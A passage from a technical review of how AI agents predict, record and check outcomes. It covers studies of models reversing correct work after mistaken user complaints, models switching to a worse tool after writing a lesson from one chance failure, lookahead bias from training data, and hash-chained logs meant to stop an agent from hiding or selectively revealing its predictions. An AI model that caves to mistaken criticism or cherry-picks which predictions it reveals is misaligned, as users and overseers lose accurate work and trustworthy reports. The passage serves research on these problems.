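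$$\log\frac{P(z=1\mid e,u)}{P(z=0\mid e,u)}=\log\frac{P(z=1\mid e)}{P(z=0\mid e)}+\log\frac{P(u\mid z=1,e)}{P(u\mid z=0,e)}.$$

Suppose an agent was 95% sure its code was correct, which is odds of 19 to 1, and then a user complains. If users are twice as likely to complain when the code is wrong, the complaint should halve the odds to 9.5 to 1, or about 90%. An agent that also rereads its old evidence in light of the complaint changes the starting odds as well, and so counts the complaint twice.

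### Before or after the complaint

The experiment most relevant to timing used 20 finished reports and calculations. A simulated user wrongly criticised the 15 that were correct and accurately pointed out the fault in each of the other five. Testing five models gave 75 trials on correct drafts and 25 on faulty ones. Bui counted a false reversal when mistaken criticism led the agent to change something right into something wrong.

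| Record | False reversals on correct drafts | Faulty drafts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 of 75 (54.7%) | 24 of 25 |
| Written after the complaint | 34 of 75 (45.3%) | 24 of 25 |
| Written before, without probabilities | 32 of 75 (42.7%) | 23 of 25 |
| Written before, with probabilities | 9 of 75 (12.0%) | 23 of 25 |

The second and fourth rows use the same request for a record and the same rule for revising, so the main difference is whether the agent had read the complaint when it wrote the record. Writing the record after reading the complaint achieved less than a quarter of the improvement. Bui's explanation is that the agent adopts the critic's view after reading the complaint and so records weaker claims. The rule then permits the change because the recorded probabilities are already low.

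However, a record written in advance but without probabilities did little better than one written too late. That version also had a different rule, which told the agent to change any claim that the message contradicted, and an agent could easily take a mistaken complaint as a contradiction. The 75 trials come from only 15 drafts, so they are weaker evidence than 75 independent trials would be. Only the four smaller models benefited. The largest, Gemini 4.0 Argon, had no false reversals without a record and one with a record.

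In a separate set of runs on the same drafts, Bui tested a simpler remedy, an instruction to stand firm unless the user gave new evidence, with no record. The five models made 35 false reversals in 75 trials with no method, 4 with the instruction alone, and none with the full method. Most of the protection in those runs could therefore have come from the instruction to stand firm.

The case for keeping a record depends on how agents respond when the user is right. Bui tested this on 476 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, with half of the hints correct and half mistaken. Bui measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of mistaken hints resisted and the share of correct hints accepted. The full method beat the stand-firm instruction on all four models, but only by 0.2 to 3 percentage points. The difference was larger in a small coding test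 where users reported real bugs in unfinished work. Agents told to stand firm left the code unchanged after 6 of 11 valid reports. Agents with a record attempted a fix after all 11, as did agents with neither the record nor the instruction.

In patch review, which produced the largest numbers, ordinary agents lost about as much confidence in correct code as in faulty code after a complaint that named no failing case. They reversed their verdict on 12.2% of the requirements they had correctly judged to be met, compared with 0.02% (1 of 6,130) for agents with a record. But the rule requires agents to keep any claim they rate at 50% or more when the complaint is vague, so a figure close to zero mostly shows that they followed the rule. When Bui used a program to enforce a similar rule with a cutoff of 75%, balanced accuracy fell to about 50%, which is what an agent would score by ignoring all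 feedback.

### When the early record is wrong

Recording claims early can also make an agent keep its mistakes. In one test, agents did a financial calculation and then received a reply that was usually a helpful correction. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 74% of these tasks normally but only 42% when it recorded its claims first, because its early answers were often wrong and it stuck to them. Gemini 4.0 Argon made better first attempts, and its pass rate fell only from 86% to 84%.

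Unfinished code caused similar trouble. When the four smaller models received valid and mistaken complaints while coding, they completed 35 of 80 tasks with no record, 22 when they wrote one at every turn, and 29 when they wrote one only if they were less than 90% sure of their work. A record written before any test has run is mostly guesses, and the rule protects a guess rated at 60% as much as a tested result.

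A record meant to prevent bias can also contain it. One agent had met all six goals of its task and rightly kept its work after a vague complaint. But when it updated its record, it wrote that the work needed revision and cited the complaint as evidence. After a second complaint, it rewrote the module and then met only one of the six goals. A record protects only against messages that arrive after it is written, and the agent wrote this one after the first complaint.

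Bui also tried the method without a user. The agent finished a draft, listed the claims it depended on and rechecked the least certain one before submitting. On 500 questions per model from Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy rose by 1 to 5 percentage points and the Brier score improved for all four models tested. Part of the improvement in the Brier score may come from the prompt's instructions to multiply the probabilities of the claims and to report no more than 80% if any claim was below 85%, which would help any overconfident model. In a comparison on 30 coding tasks, the method raised the number completed from 16 to 22, but just reviewing the work before submission raised it to 21.

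Bui's study supports writing an assessment of finished, tested work before reading a response to it. It is weaker evidence about how agents react to results, because the models were responding to complaints, which are opinions and may be mistaken, rather than to facts about the code such as a failed test. Models also tend to agree with users for reasons unrelated to hindsight, and the experiments don't separate this tendency from the reinterpretation of earlier evidence. The users were simulated, their mistaken complaints were usually brief, and Bui tested only Gemini models. Of the 85 main comparisons, 25 remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, including the patch-review result and the rise in the share of drafts that passed after review.

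### Lessons from an unlucky failure

Real outcomes can mislead an agent too, because sound decisions sometimes fail by chance. Many agents write lessons after a task and read them before the next one. ReasoningBank, one such system, gives the model different instructions after a success and after a failure. After a failure, the model has to work out why the run failed and how to prevent this in future. If the decision was sound, the model may write a lesson that makes its next decision worse.

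Nakayashiki used 256 synthetic worlds to test how knowing the result changes a model's judgement. Each world has a routine job, such as exporting sales records, and two tools that cost the same and differ only in reliability. A log gives the results of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded in 80 to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50 to 70%. In one world, with 240 runs of each tool, the better tool succeeded 202 times (84.2%) and the other 145 times (60.4%). One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate to 83.8% (202 of 241), which is no reason to switch.

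For each world, Nakayashiki scripted four earlier runs, one for each combination of tool (better or worse) and result (success or a temporary error). Because he assigned the results himself, they were not evidence of whether the choice had been good. A model read one of these runs and wrote a lesson from it, following slightly modified instructions from ReasoningBank. A new session of the same model then received the log, the result of the previous run and one note from memory, and named the tool it would call first. The note was either the lesson from that run, the lesson from the run with the opposite result, an irrelevant fact, or a bare order to use the worse tool.

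In Nakayashiki's experiment, eleven models gave about 90,000 answers. Pilot runs had shaped the design, but Nakayashiki published and timestamped the plan, code and prompts before making any of the calls included in the results, much as Vaccaro recommends for cheap experiments. All the models had a log, which showed that the better tool was still better after it failed by chance. They chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs when they also had the lesson from that failure, compared with 0.4% when they had either an irrelevant note or a lesson from a success.

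The lesson had this effect only when it followed the reported failure. When models read the same lesson after a reported success, they chose the worse tool in 0.2% of runs. The experiment did not include a note that repeated the failure without drawing a lesson, so reading about the failure twice may explain part of the effect.

### When switching is an error

Abandoning the better tool after it fails is a mistake if failures are independent, because the last failure then has no bearing on the next run. But if the tool has just broken, it may still be broken, and trying the other one is sensible. In half of the worlds, the log included a note that failures were independent one-off events. In the other half, it had no information either way.

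Nakayashiki's main measure is a difference between differences. With the lesson, the rate of choosing the worse tool was 11.6% after a failure and 0.1% after a success. With the irrelevant note, it was 0.4% and 0.1%. The effect is $(11.6-0.1)-(0.4-0.1)=11.2$ percentage points. It was 18.1 points in the worlds that left independence open and 4.2 points in those that stated it. Most of the effect therefore came from worlds where a cautious agent might have had a reason to switch, although the lesson added no new observations. The 4.2-point effect in the other worlds reflects clear errors. The two groups contained different worlds, so the comparison doesn't prove that stating independence caused the smaller effect.

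The models also differed greatly in how often they chose the worse tool after reading their own lesson from a failure. Qwen 3.8 Max did so in 39.1% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Each model read only its own lessons, so the results don't show whether the weaker models wrote worse lessons or relied on them too much.

Examples suggest that a model can misapply a reasonable lesson, but can also treat a single failure as chance. Qwen wrote a reasonable lesson about a backup job, advising an agent to try the other tool in the same run if the first one fails. In the next run, Qwen applied the lesson before anything had failed and started with the worse tool. In another world, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that one failure was "expected variance" and advised keeping the more reliable tool.

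Lucky successes did much less harm. After the worse tool worked, models chose it in 0.4% of next runs with the lesson and in 0.3% with an irrelevant note. Nakayashiki suggests that the failure instruction may cause this asymmetry, because it is worded as if something went wrong and needs changing. Two changes to the instructions reduced the effect, which fits this explanation. Adding a short instruction to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the rate after an unlucky failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using a single instruction for both outcomes, which allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%.

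Neither change helped every model, and the test was easy for both, because no failure in the study meant that a tool had become less reliable. An instruction that makes an agent ignore bad luck might also make it slow to notice a broken tool. The study also covers only one lesson, read once, in a choice between two tools that the agent never runs. Language models did most of the work on the study, including the drafting, and no outside person had reviewed it.

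### Why this is outcome bias

Nakayashiki found outcome bias, since a bad result changed how the models treated a good decision. Nakayashiki measured this by the models' next choice of tool, whereas Baron and Hershey had asked people to rate a surgeon's decision. The tools' success rates were in the log, and models given an irrelevant note almost always used those rates correctly. Hindsight bias would mean that a model overestimated how predictable the tool's failure was because it knew of the failure, and Nakayashiki never asked for such an estimate.

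If the agent had written "84% likely to work" before the run, that would guard against hindsight bias. But every model already had the same information from the log, and some still switched. A recorded forecast might therefore need an instruction on how to use it, such as to ask whether the result was surprising enough to justify a new rule. This is untested, because the study had no condition with a written forecast.

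### When the result is in the training data

Lookahead bias occurs when a model's forecast of a past event draws on knowledge of the result from its training data. For example, to test forecasting without waiting for events to happen, researchers might give a model only the news from the month before an election held several years ago and ask who will win. If the training data included later articles about the winner, the model may answer correctly by remembering the result. Its score would then overstate how well it can forecast an election that hasn't happened yet.

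Researchers can check whether a model already knows a result with a recall probe, which asks for the result directly and leaves out the evidence a forecaster would need. If the model can name an election's winner from the date and office alone, its forecast for that election isn't a fair test of its ability to predict. A model that fails the probe may still give the winner a higher probability because it has read many articles in which that person held the office, so failing doesn't prove that the forecast is a fair test.

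Another method compares performance on events before and after the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. If a model gets 80% of questions right for the year before its cutoff and 60% for the year after, memory may explain the drop, but the later questions may also have been harder. Testing an older model, whose training ended before both years, on the same questions helps separate the two explanations. If it scores 62% and 58%, difficulty accounts for about 4 of the 20 points, and memory probably explains most of the rest. This assumes that the newer model's greater ability would help equally in both years.

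People keep writing about an event for years, so a model's training data usually contains much less about the last months before its stated cutoff than about earlier periods. A gradual decline in accuracy towards that date is therefore compatible with lookahead bias. Later training stages can also add newer material, so the model may already have seen the answers to questions from just after the cutoff.

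Researchers can also read the reasons a model gives for its forecast. If the model is supposed to be reasoning in March but mentions a resignation that happened in May, it has used later knowledge. Counting such cases gives a leakage rate, but this misses later knowledge that affects the probability without appearing in the text. A model that refuses to answer or gives vague forecasts would also have a low leakage rate, so the rate is useful only if researchers also measure the quality of the answers.

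Telling a model to forget everything after a certain date can stop it from mentioning a later event without stopping that event from influencing its estimate. Christian and Mazor's results give a reason to doubt such instructions. When their models were told to imagine that they didn't know something, they answered less like a copy that really didn't know it. That information was in the context, though, and knowledge from training may behave differently. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites more directly relevant work by Li and colleagues (2026), which reports limitations in simulated ignorance for forecasting.

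Self-blinding, which means putting the question to a fresh copy of the model, doesn't solve this either, because the copy has had the same training. Removing names and dates from the question may stop the model from recognising the event, but it also removes information that a real forecaster would have had. An older model whose training ended before the event is a better option, though its score may be a poor guide to how a newer model would do. The most reliable approach is to use events from after the model's training ended and to keep later reports out of its context, including any that a search tool might return.

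An agent that predicts what its own new code will do is less likely to know the result already, because nobody has run that code before. But tests of agents often use old software whose history is public. Bogomolov and Zharov's examples, for instance, came from GitHub bug reports with known fixes, so a model could in principle have read about a fix during training and predicted the test result from memory. Researchers can check for this by editing the code so that the correct result changes. A model that still predicts the original result is probably relying on memory, or on names and comments that the edit left in place.

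## How to ask for a prediction and record it

A forecaster who can't yet know the result may still give an answer that nobody can score, or a number that depends more on the question's wording than on what the forecaster expects. To avoid this, researchers have to choose what form the prediction takes, where its number comes from and who makes it. They then have to store the prediction so that nobody can change it later.

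### Five forms of one prediction

Suppose an agent has changed a project's settings so that the tests run in eight parallel processes. The tests took 12 minutes before the change, and the agent is about to time them again. It could predict the result in five ways.

| Form | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Free text | The suite will be much faster, but the database tests will hold it back. |
| Category | Under 5 minutes (the other options are 5 to 7 minutes and over 7 minutes) |
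| Probability | 80% that it takes under 5 minutes |
| Interval with a stated level | 90% that it takes between 2.5 and 7 minutes |
| Full distribution | Under 2.5 minutes: 5%; 2.5 to 3.5: 30%; 3.5 to 5: 45%; 5 to 7: 15%; over 7: 5% |

A free-text prediction can mention things nobody thought to ask about, such as the database tests, but someone has to judge whether it came true. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) uses a language model as the judge, which compares the prediction with the actual next observation and decides whether the agent was right about the effect of its action. The wording doesn't have to match, but a prediction that adds events that didn't happen counts as wrong. A judge would still have trouble scoring "much faster" if the suite took 8 minutes.

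A program can score a predicted category without a judge, as in Bogomolov and Zharov's pass-or-fail tests. A probability shows how certain the agent was, which a category doesn't, and lets researchers measure calibration and discrimination. But a probability covers only one threshold, so the agent gets the same score whether the test suite takes 2 minutes or 4, if both times fall on the same side of the threshold.

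An interval suits a quantity such as running time. Researchers can check how often the intervals contain the true value, and also how wide they are, since an interval from zero to a year would always be right. Models tend to give intervals that are far too narrow. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models to estimate population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious, with 95% intervals. Depending on the model and its settings, only 9 to 44% of the intervals contained the true value. Agents that work from data have the same problem. In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of data-science agents, every model did worst on how often its intervals contained the true value. When GPT-5.5's estimate was roughly right but its interval missed the true value, the interval would have needed to be six to eight times as wide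 to contain it.

Asking a model for a higher confidence level doesn't make its intervals much more reliable. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found that intervals contained the truth about equally often whether they asked for 90% or 99% coverage. Using past errors to adjust new intervals works better. Hobor and colleagues did this with a version of conformal prediction, which measures how far each past estimate was from the truth, in multiples of the width of the interval the model gave. If 95% of past estimates were within two widths, the new interval is adjusted to extend two of its original widths on each side of the estimate. This brought coverage close to 95% in most groups, but it requires new cases to resemble the old ones.

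A full distribution contains the most information. The one in the table gives both the 80% chance of finishing within 5 minutes and the 90% interval, and it would still be useful if someone later cared about a limit of 3.5 minutes. However, the agent has to produce more numbers and make them add up to 100%. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, An-Sheng Jhang asked four models for the probabilities of three options, exactly one of which was true. The average error was 8.7 percentage points when the models were told to make the numbers total 100%, and 7.4 when that instruction was left out and the numbers were rescaled afterwards. Asking about each option separately took three times as many calls and was not reliably better.

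### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a probability is to ask the model to write one. This works with any model, but the model may write a number it often uses rather than one based on the task.

Token probabilities are the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before it writes one. If the question is whether the suite will take under 5 minutes, and the model gives "yes" 0.60 and "no" 0.15, then counting only these two answers, the probability of "yes" is $0.60/(0.60+0.15) = 80\%$. For an answer with $T$ tokens, researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $(p_1p_2\cdots p_T)^{1/T}$, so that long answers don't score lower just because they are long.

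Researchers can also combine these methods by reading the probabilities of the digits in a stated number. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model's answer begins with "0." and the next token is a digit $d$. The confidence is

$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10}+0.05\right).$$

If the model gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4, then $c = 0.89$. The written answer would show only one of the two digits.

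The third method is to ask the same question many times in separate sessions and count the answers. If 14 of 20 answers are "yes", the estimate is 70%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it takes 20 calls. It also measures how consistent the model is, so a model that makes the same mistake every time would appear certain.

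None of these methods has proved best. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, cite one study in which stated probabilities did better than sampled ones, another in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and a third in which agreement between samples did better. Their own experiment suggests why comparisons disagree. For short answers from five small open models, they kept each answer and its stated probability fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability.

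| Source of the number | Calibration error | Chance that a correct answer gets a higher number than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.43 | 70% |
| Tokens, after the question alone | 0.31 | 57% |
| Tokens, after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.31 | 76% |

The average token score rose from 0.15 after the question alone to 0.73 after the original prompt, although the answers were identical. On each measure, changing the text reversed which method was better in 8 of the 20 model-dataset combinations. When a model is used to judge whether its own answer is reliable, Kim and Kang recommend using the prompt that produced the answer. But they tested answers given without reasoning. If an agent reasons before answering "yes", the token probability of "yes" may be close to 1 even if the reasoning was weak.

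In one older model, token probabilities gave much better intervals than asking the model directly. When Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for 95% intervals, 59% contained the true value, compared with 89% of the intervals built from its token probabilities. They could test only one of their commercial models this way because the other providers didn't release enough token probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated by one method and badly by another, so researchers should report which method they used.

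An agent's stated confidence also needs to beat a trivial forecast. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) followed four models through runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence late in the runs, so a record should include the step at which the agent made its prediction.

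### Round numbers, scales and reasoning

Models use only a few of the numbers on the scale when they rate their confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most-used numbers made up 78 to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 to 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were correct. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 didn't spread the ratings out, because the models kept choosing numbers near the top.

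In every model tested, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly more clearly on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. But an unusual scale can make the numbers less accurate. Jhang gave four models probability problems with known answers and found that scales of 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 raised the average error by 7 to 12 percentage points compared with 0 to 100. Jhang didn't run this comparison with a scale of 0 to 20, so the results don't conflict. They suggest keeping percentages when someone will use the probability itself, and testing a coarser scale when only the ranking matters.

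Smaller changes in wording can matter too. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the answer scale and whether the prompt asked for a "probability" or a "confidence". Larger models gave more stable answers across these versions. Researchers who want to compare an agent's predictions over time should keep the prompt fixed.

Reasoning before answering helps when the answer can be worked out from the information given. On Jhang's probability problems, asking models to show their arithmetic reduced the average error from 5.1 to 0.8 points. Hobor and colleagues, whose questions depended on knowledge of the world, found no consistent improvement in accuracy or coverage from more reasoning. An agent's predictions can involve both kinds of question. For example, the agent can work out from the code which tests will run in parallel, but it can't learn how busy the machine is by reasoning.

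### Several estimates

Averaging several estimates reduces error if they differ. Let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $B$ estimates $p_1,\dots,p_B$. Then

$$(\bar p-y)^2=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(p_b-y)^2-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(p_b-\bar p)^2.$$

When you average several estimates, the squared error of the result equals the mean of their squared errors minus their variance. Suppose two estimates are 60% and 90% and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, while their mean of 75% has a squared error of 0.0625. If both estimates had been 75%, averaging them would not have reduced the error.

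Estimates from language models often differ too little for averaging to help much. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten separate GPT-5.1 forecasts lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), which tested forecasts of 104 football matches, averaging across models improved on the typical model by only 0.0047. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), the best combination of five forecasts came from four different models. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy by itself, but it contributed most because its forecasts were the least like the others. However, the researchers chose the combination by its score on the same 113 questions they used to report the result. Only averages of repeated forecasts from the same model are useful for testing one agent's world model.

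An option that uses less compute is to ask for several estimates in one reply. Jhang's study tested whether this makes models less biased. In the basic version, the model gives five estimates, each with a weight for how likely it is to be right, and a program calculates the weighted average. One model was asked how likely it is that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%. When asked for a single number, it had given 2%. The five estimates aren't independent, because the earlier ones in the reply can influence the later ones.

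Asking for five estimates instead of one reduced bias in some models and increased it in others. In one test, Jhang told models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the answer should have been close to 100%. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 percentage points but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2. In another test, Jhang showed models an irrelevant random number before they estimated a quantity. Qwen3-8B's estimates followed that number almost fully when it gave one estimate, and about a third as much when it gave five. The number had a small influence on gpt-oss-120b, which grew when the model gave five estimates. These anchoring results were not preregistered, so they are weaker evidence.

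A later preregistered experiment separated the effect of asking for several estimates from the effect of asking for weights. Four models solved problems that required either updating a probability on new evidence or combining the success rates of two groups, which were sometimes worded as failure rates.

| Request | Average error when updating on evidence | Average error when combining rates |
|---|---|---|
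| One number | 5.1 points | 7.9 points |
| One number, with arithmetic shown | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 |

Asking for weights made both kinds of answer worse. The request itself seems to have led the models to write worse estimates, because when Jhang ignored the weights in the same replies and took a plain average, the errors changed by only about 0.05 points. Several estimates did beat a single number on the second kind of problem, but when the models also gave weights, most of that gain came from one model, Gemma 4 26B.

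Asking for one main estimate first and then five more in ascending order also looked promising in Jhang's pilot, but neither part of this format had a reliable effect across the four models in a preregistered follow-up. A sensible default is to ask for one number, allow reasoning, and repeat the question in separate sessions if the budget permits.

### The acting agent or a fresh copy

The acting agent can make the prediction in the same context where it chooses the action. The prediction then reflects everything the agent has seen, including its own plans, so it is the most direct measure of what the agent expected. It may also be biased in favor of the agent's own work. Kim and Kang found that models rated their own wrong answers about 4 percentage points higher than another model's wrong answers to the same questions, even without being told which answers were their own.

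A prediction from a fresh copy of the agent that sees only the task and the proposed action shows how predictable the result is without the acting agent's history. If the acting agent gives its patch a 90% chance of working and the fresh copy gives it 50%, the acting agent may have learned something useful while working, or it may have convinced itself that a bad plan would work. The outcomes of many such cases would show which is more common.

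The question can also change what the agent does. After writing a prediction such as "80%", the agent may run an extra check, choose a safer command, or stick to its plan to stay consistent. It is better to save the agent's state just before the action, ask a copy that has the full history, and let the original continue without seeing the question or the answer. The prompt should name the exact action the original is about to take, because the copy might choose a different one. To measure how much the question affects the agent's actions, researchers can ask the acting agent itself on a random half of tasks and compare its actions with those on the other half.

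*SearchHorizonBench* (2026) uses saved states in another way. It stops a question-answering agent at a point where the agent could either answer immediately or search for more evidence. A predictor estimates how likely each option is to produce a correct answer, and the benchmark then runs both options from that saved state. In ordinary use, an agent takes only one action, so the forecast for the other can't be checked.

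### What to fix before the action

A prediction should describe a registered event, an outcome defined in advance by a measurement and a threshold. In the example, the event could be "the suite finishes in under 300 seconds, according to the logging program". The record also needs the probability, the exact action, the time, and rules for awkward cases such as a crash.

It is just as important to record what information the agent had when it made the forecast. A forecast of 80% means something different if the agent has only read the settings file than if it has already timed half the tests. The simplest way to record this is to save the full context or a reference to a saved copy. The record should also name the model and its settings, since the same product name may refer to a different model a month later.

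An append-only log is a file or database that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to edit or delete old ones. One way to make changes visible is to use a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a text. Changing even one character of the text gives a different hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice find another text with the same one. If each entry includes the previous entry's hash, then

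$$d_i=H(r_i,\,d_{i-1}),$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $r_i$ is the new record and $d_{i-1}$ is the previous hash. Changing an old record changes every later hash. An agent with control over the whole log could still recalculate them all, so the latest hash should regularly go to someone outside its control.

A forecaster can also use a hash to commit to a prediction without revealing it. The forecaster publishes the hash before the action and the text afterwards, so anyone can check that they match. The text should include a long random string, because otherwise a reader could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches.

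A timestamp from an independent service proves that a record existed by a certain time. The agent's own clock is weak evidence, and the date in a Git commit (a saved version in a common system for tracking files) comes from the author's computer, so the useful date is when an outside host received the commit. Jhang published the main study's plan in a commit on October 22, 2026, before formal data collection, and listed later changes in dated addenda.

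Neither a hash nor a timestamp proves that the agent hadn't already run the action. To rule this out, every command from the agent and any helper agents it starts has to pass through a logging program they can't avoid. Running the task in a newly created environment also removes results from earlier sessions.

Hashes don't show whether the agent discarded other predictions either. An agent could commit to both "under 5 minutes" and "5 minutes or more", then reveal only the correct one. For ten yes-or-no events, it could commit to all 1,024 possible sets of answers and reveal only the correct set. Numbering the entries and requiring the agent to reveal all of them prevents this, provided it has nowhere else to register predictions. The logging program can also block each command until exactly one prediction has been stored for it.

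With these safeguards, the record for the test suite might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Log entry | 46, with the hash of entry 45 |
| Time | November 12, 2026, 14:03:20 UTC, from an independent timestamp service |
| Forecaster | A copy of the acting agent with its full history; model version and settings saved |
| Step | 31 |
| Action | Run the full test suite once in eight processes, using the saved version of the code |
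| Event | Every test reports a result, and the suite finishes in under 5 minutes |
| Measurement | Time from the start of the command to its end, according to the logging program |
| Threshold | Under 300 seconds; exactly 300 seconds counts as false |
| Probability | 80%, stated by the model after reasoning |
| Reason | Most tests are independent, but the database tests have to run one at a time |
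| Information available | The settings file, the test code and one earlier run without parallel processes (12 minutes) |
| Earlier parallel runs | None in the log, which covers every command since the environment was created |
| Awkward cases | A crash or a run that never ends counts as false; a power cut means the prediction was not tested |

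## How to decide whether a prediction came true

A prediction that a test suite will finish in under 300 seconds is easy to settle, because anyone can check the time in the log. Without instructions to be precise, an agent may instead write "the fix should mostly work". Two people could read the same output and disagree about whether that came true.

### From a vague prediction to a registered event

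Suppose an agent has repaired the part of an import program that reads dates. The program had rejected 200 customer records, which someone saved in a file, and the agent is about to try importing them again. Each new wording of the agent's prediction in the table specifies something that the previous one left open.

| Wording | What two people could still disagree about |
|---|---|
| The fix should mostly work. | Whether "work" means that the import finishes or that the dates are right |
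| The import will accept most of the rejected records. | Whether 110 of 200 is "most" |
| The import will accept at least 180 of the 200 records. | Whether a record counts if the program stores the wrong date |
| At least 180 of the 200 records will be in the database with the date on the customer's form. | Whether the agent may edit the code and try again |
| The same, on the first run of the saved version of the code. | What to do if the program crashes or the database is offline |
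| The same, with a crash counting as false and a database outage as not tested. | Nothing obvious |

The last wording describes a registered event. The agent then gives a probability, such as 85%, in place of "should".

An easy way to check a prediction's wording is to have two people judge it against a few invented results before the agent acts. For example, the program might store 185 records but swap the day and month in 10 of them, or it might hang for an hour and then finish. If the two people disagree about whether the prediction came true, the wording needs more work.

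When most predictions come true, a high rate of agreement between judges can be misleading. If two people each judge that 90% of predictions came true, they would agree on 82% of them by chance ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible. If the two people actually agree on 92%, kappa is only $(0.92-0.82)/(1-0.82)$, or about 0.56.

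Even a precise threshold is partly arbitrary. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), research agents set their own thresholds, and four similar results got different verdicts because one threshold was 8 percentage points and the other three were 5. The record should keep the measured value next to the verdict, so that readers can tell a result of 179 correct records from one of 12.

### Exact match and structured fields

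The strictest way to compare a prediction with an observation is to require identical text. A program can check this and will always get the same result, but it rejects many predictions that are right in substance. If an agent predicts "2 failed, 10 passed" and the tool prints "10 passed, 2 failed", the match fails. Exact matching can also accept a prediction of success when the action failed, since a script may print "Done" without having written the file.

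A system's score can depend heavily on the rule for matching predictions to outcomes. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts what office software and everyday apps will return. The paper reports that the system predicted 41.1% of observations correctly in one benchmark and 82.2% in another, while a simpler system predicted about 6 to 7% correctly. But it describes the measure only as a comparison with the real observation, so readers can't tell how strict the measure is. Some of the system's predictions had the right substance with mistakes in order or formatting, and an exact match would reject all of these.

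One compromise is to apply different rules to different parts of the output. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to simulate the tools that agents use, and divides the output into three kinds of content. Anything that follows from the command and the session so far, such as the contents of a file the agent has just written, must match exactly. Details that can't be worked out from these, such as the exact version of a preinstalled compiler, only have to be plausible. Timestamps and process numbers only need the right format and a reasonable value.

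Accepting plausible details makes sense for a simulator, which has to produce a believable environment, but not for a test of what an agent expects. If an agent predicts that a folder contains a settings file and it doesn't, the prediction is false, even if it was plausible. A test of predictions should either leave such details out or check them against the facts.

Comparing structured fields avoids most problems with wording. A program extracts chosen facts from the prediction and the output, such as the exit code, the type of error and the names of failing tests, and compares them one by one. Researchers have to decide in advance how to score a partly correct answer. If an agent predicts that tests A, B and C will fail, and B, C, D and E fail, its prediction is false when the list is scored as a whole. When each test is scored separately, two of its three predicted failures are correct,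 and it has predicted two of the four actual failures.

This method misses any fact that nobody chose as a field. An agent could correctly predict the exit code and every test result but fail to predict that the run would delete a folder. The extraction program can also make mistakes, such as counting a correct prediction as false because it can't read the agent's format. The size of this error will vary with the tool and the format, so researchers should check a sample by hand.

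### Numeric tolerance

A predicted quantity rarely equals the measured one exactly, so researchers have to decide how close is close enough. A fixed margin of 10 seconds is too strict for a job that takes hours and too loose for one that takes 12 seconds. A percentage margin scales with the quantity but fails when the prediction is zero. If an agent predicts 0 errors, the margin is also 0, so even 1 actual error counts as a miss. For running times, a ratio such as "within a factor of 1.5" is often more useful. A 10% margin would treat an answer that is wrong by a factor of two the same as one that is wrong by a factor of ten, as many answers from Bogomolov and Zharov's models were.

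Researchers can calculate how often a tolerance will lead to a wrong score if they know how much the measurement varies. Suppose the run times of a command follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 seconds. With a tolerance of 5 seconds either way, an agent that predicts the true average would still fail 53% of the time. A tolerance of 16 seconds reduces this to 5%, but then a prediction that is 16 seconds above the true average would pass half the time. No tolerance eliminates both kinds of error, but averaging several runs makes both less likely.

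### A model as judge

A language model can compare a free-text prediction with the actual output and recognise that "the server will refuse the address" matches "550 Recipient address rejected". It can also overlook a small difference that matters, or accept a vague prediction because nothing in the output contradicts it.

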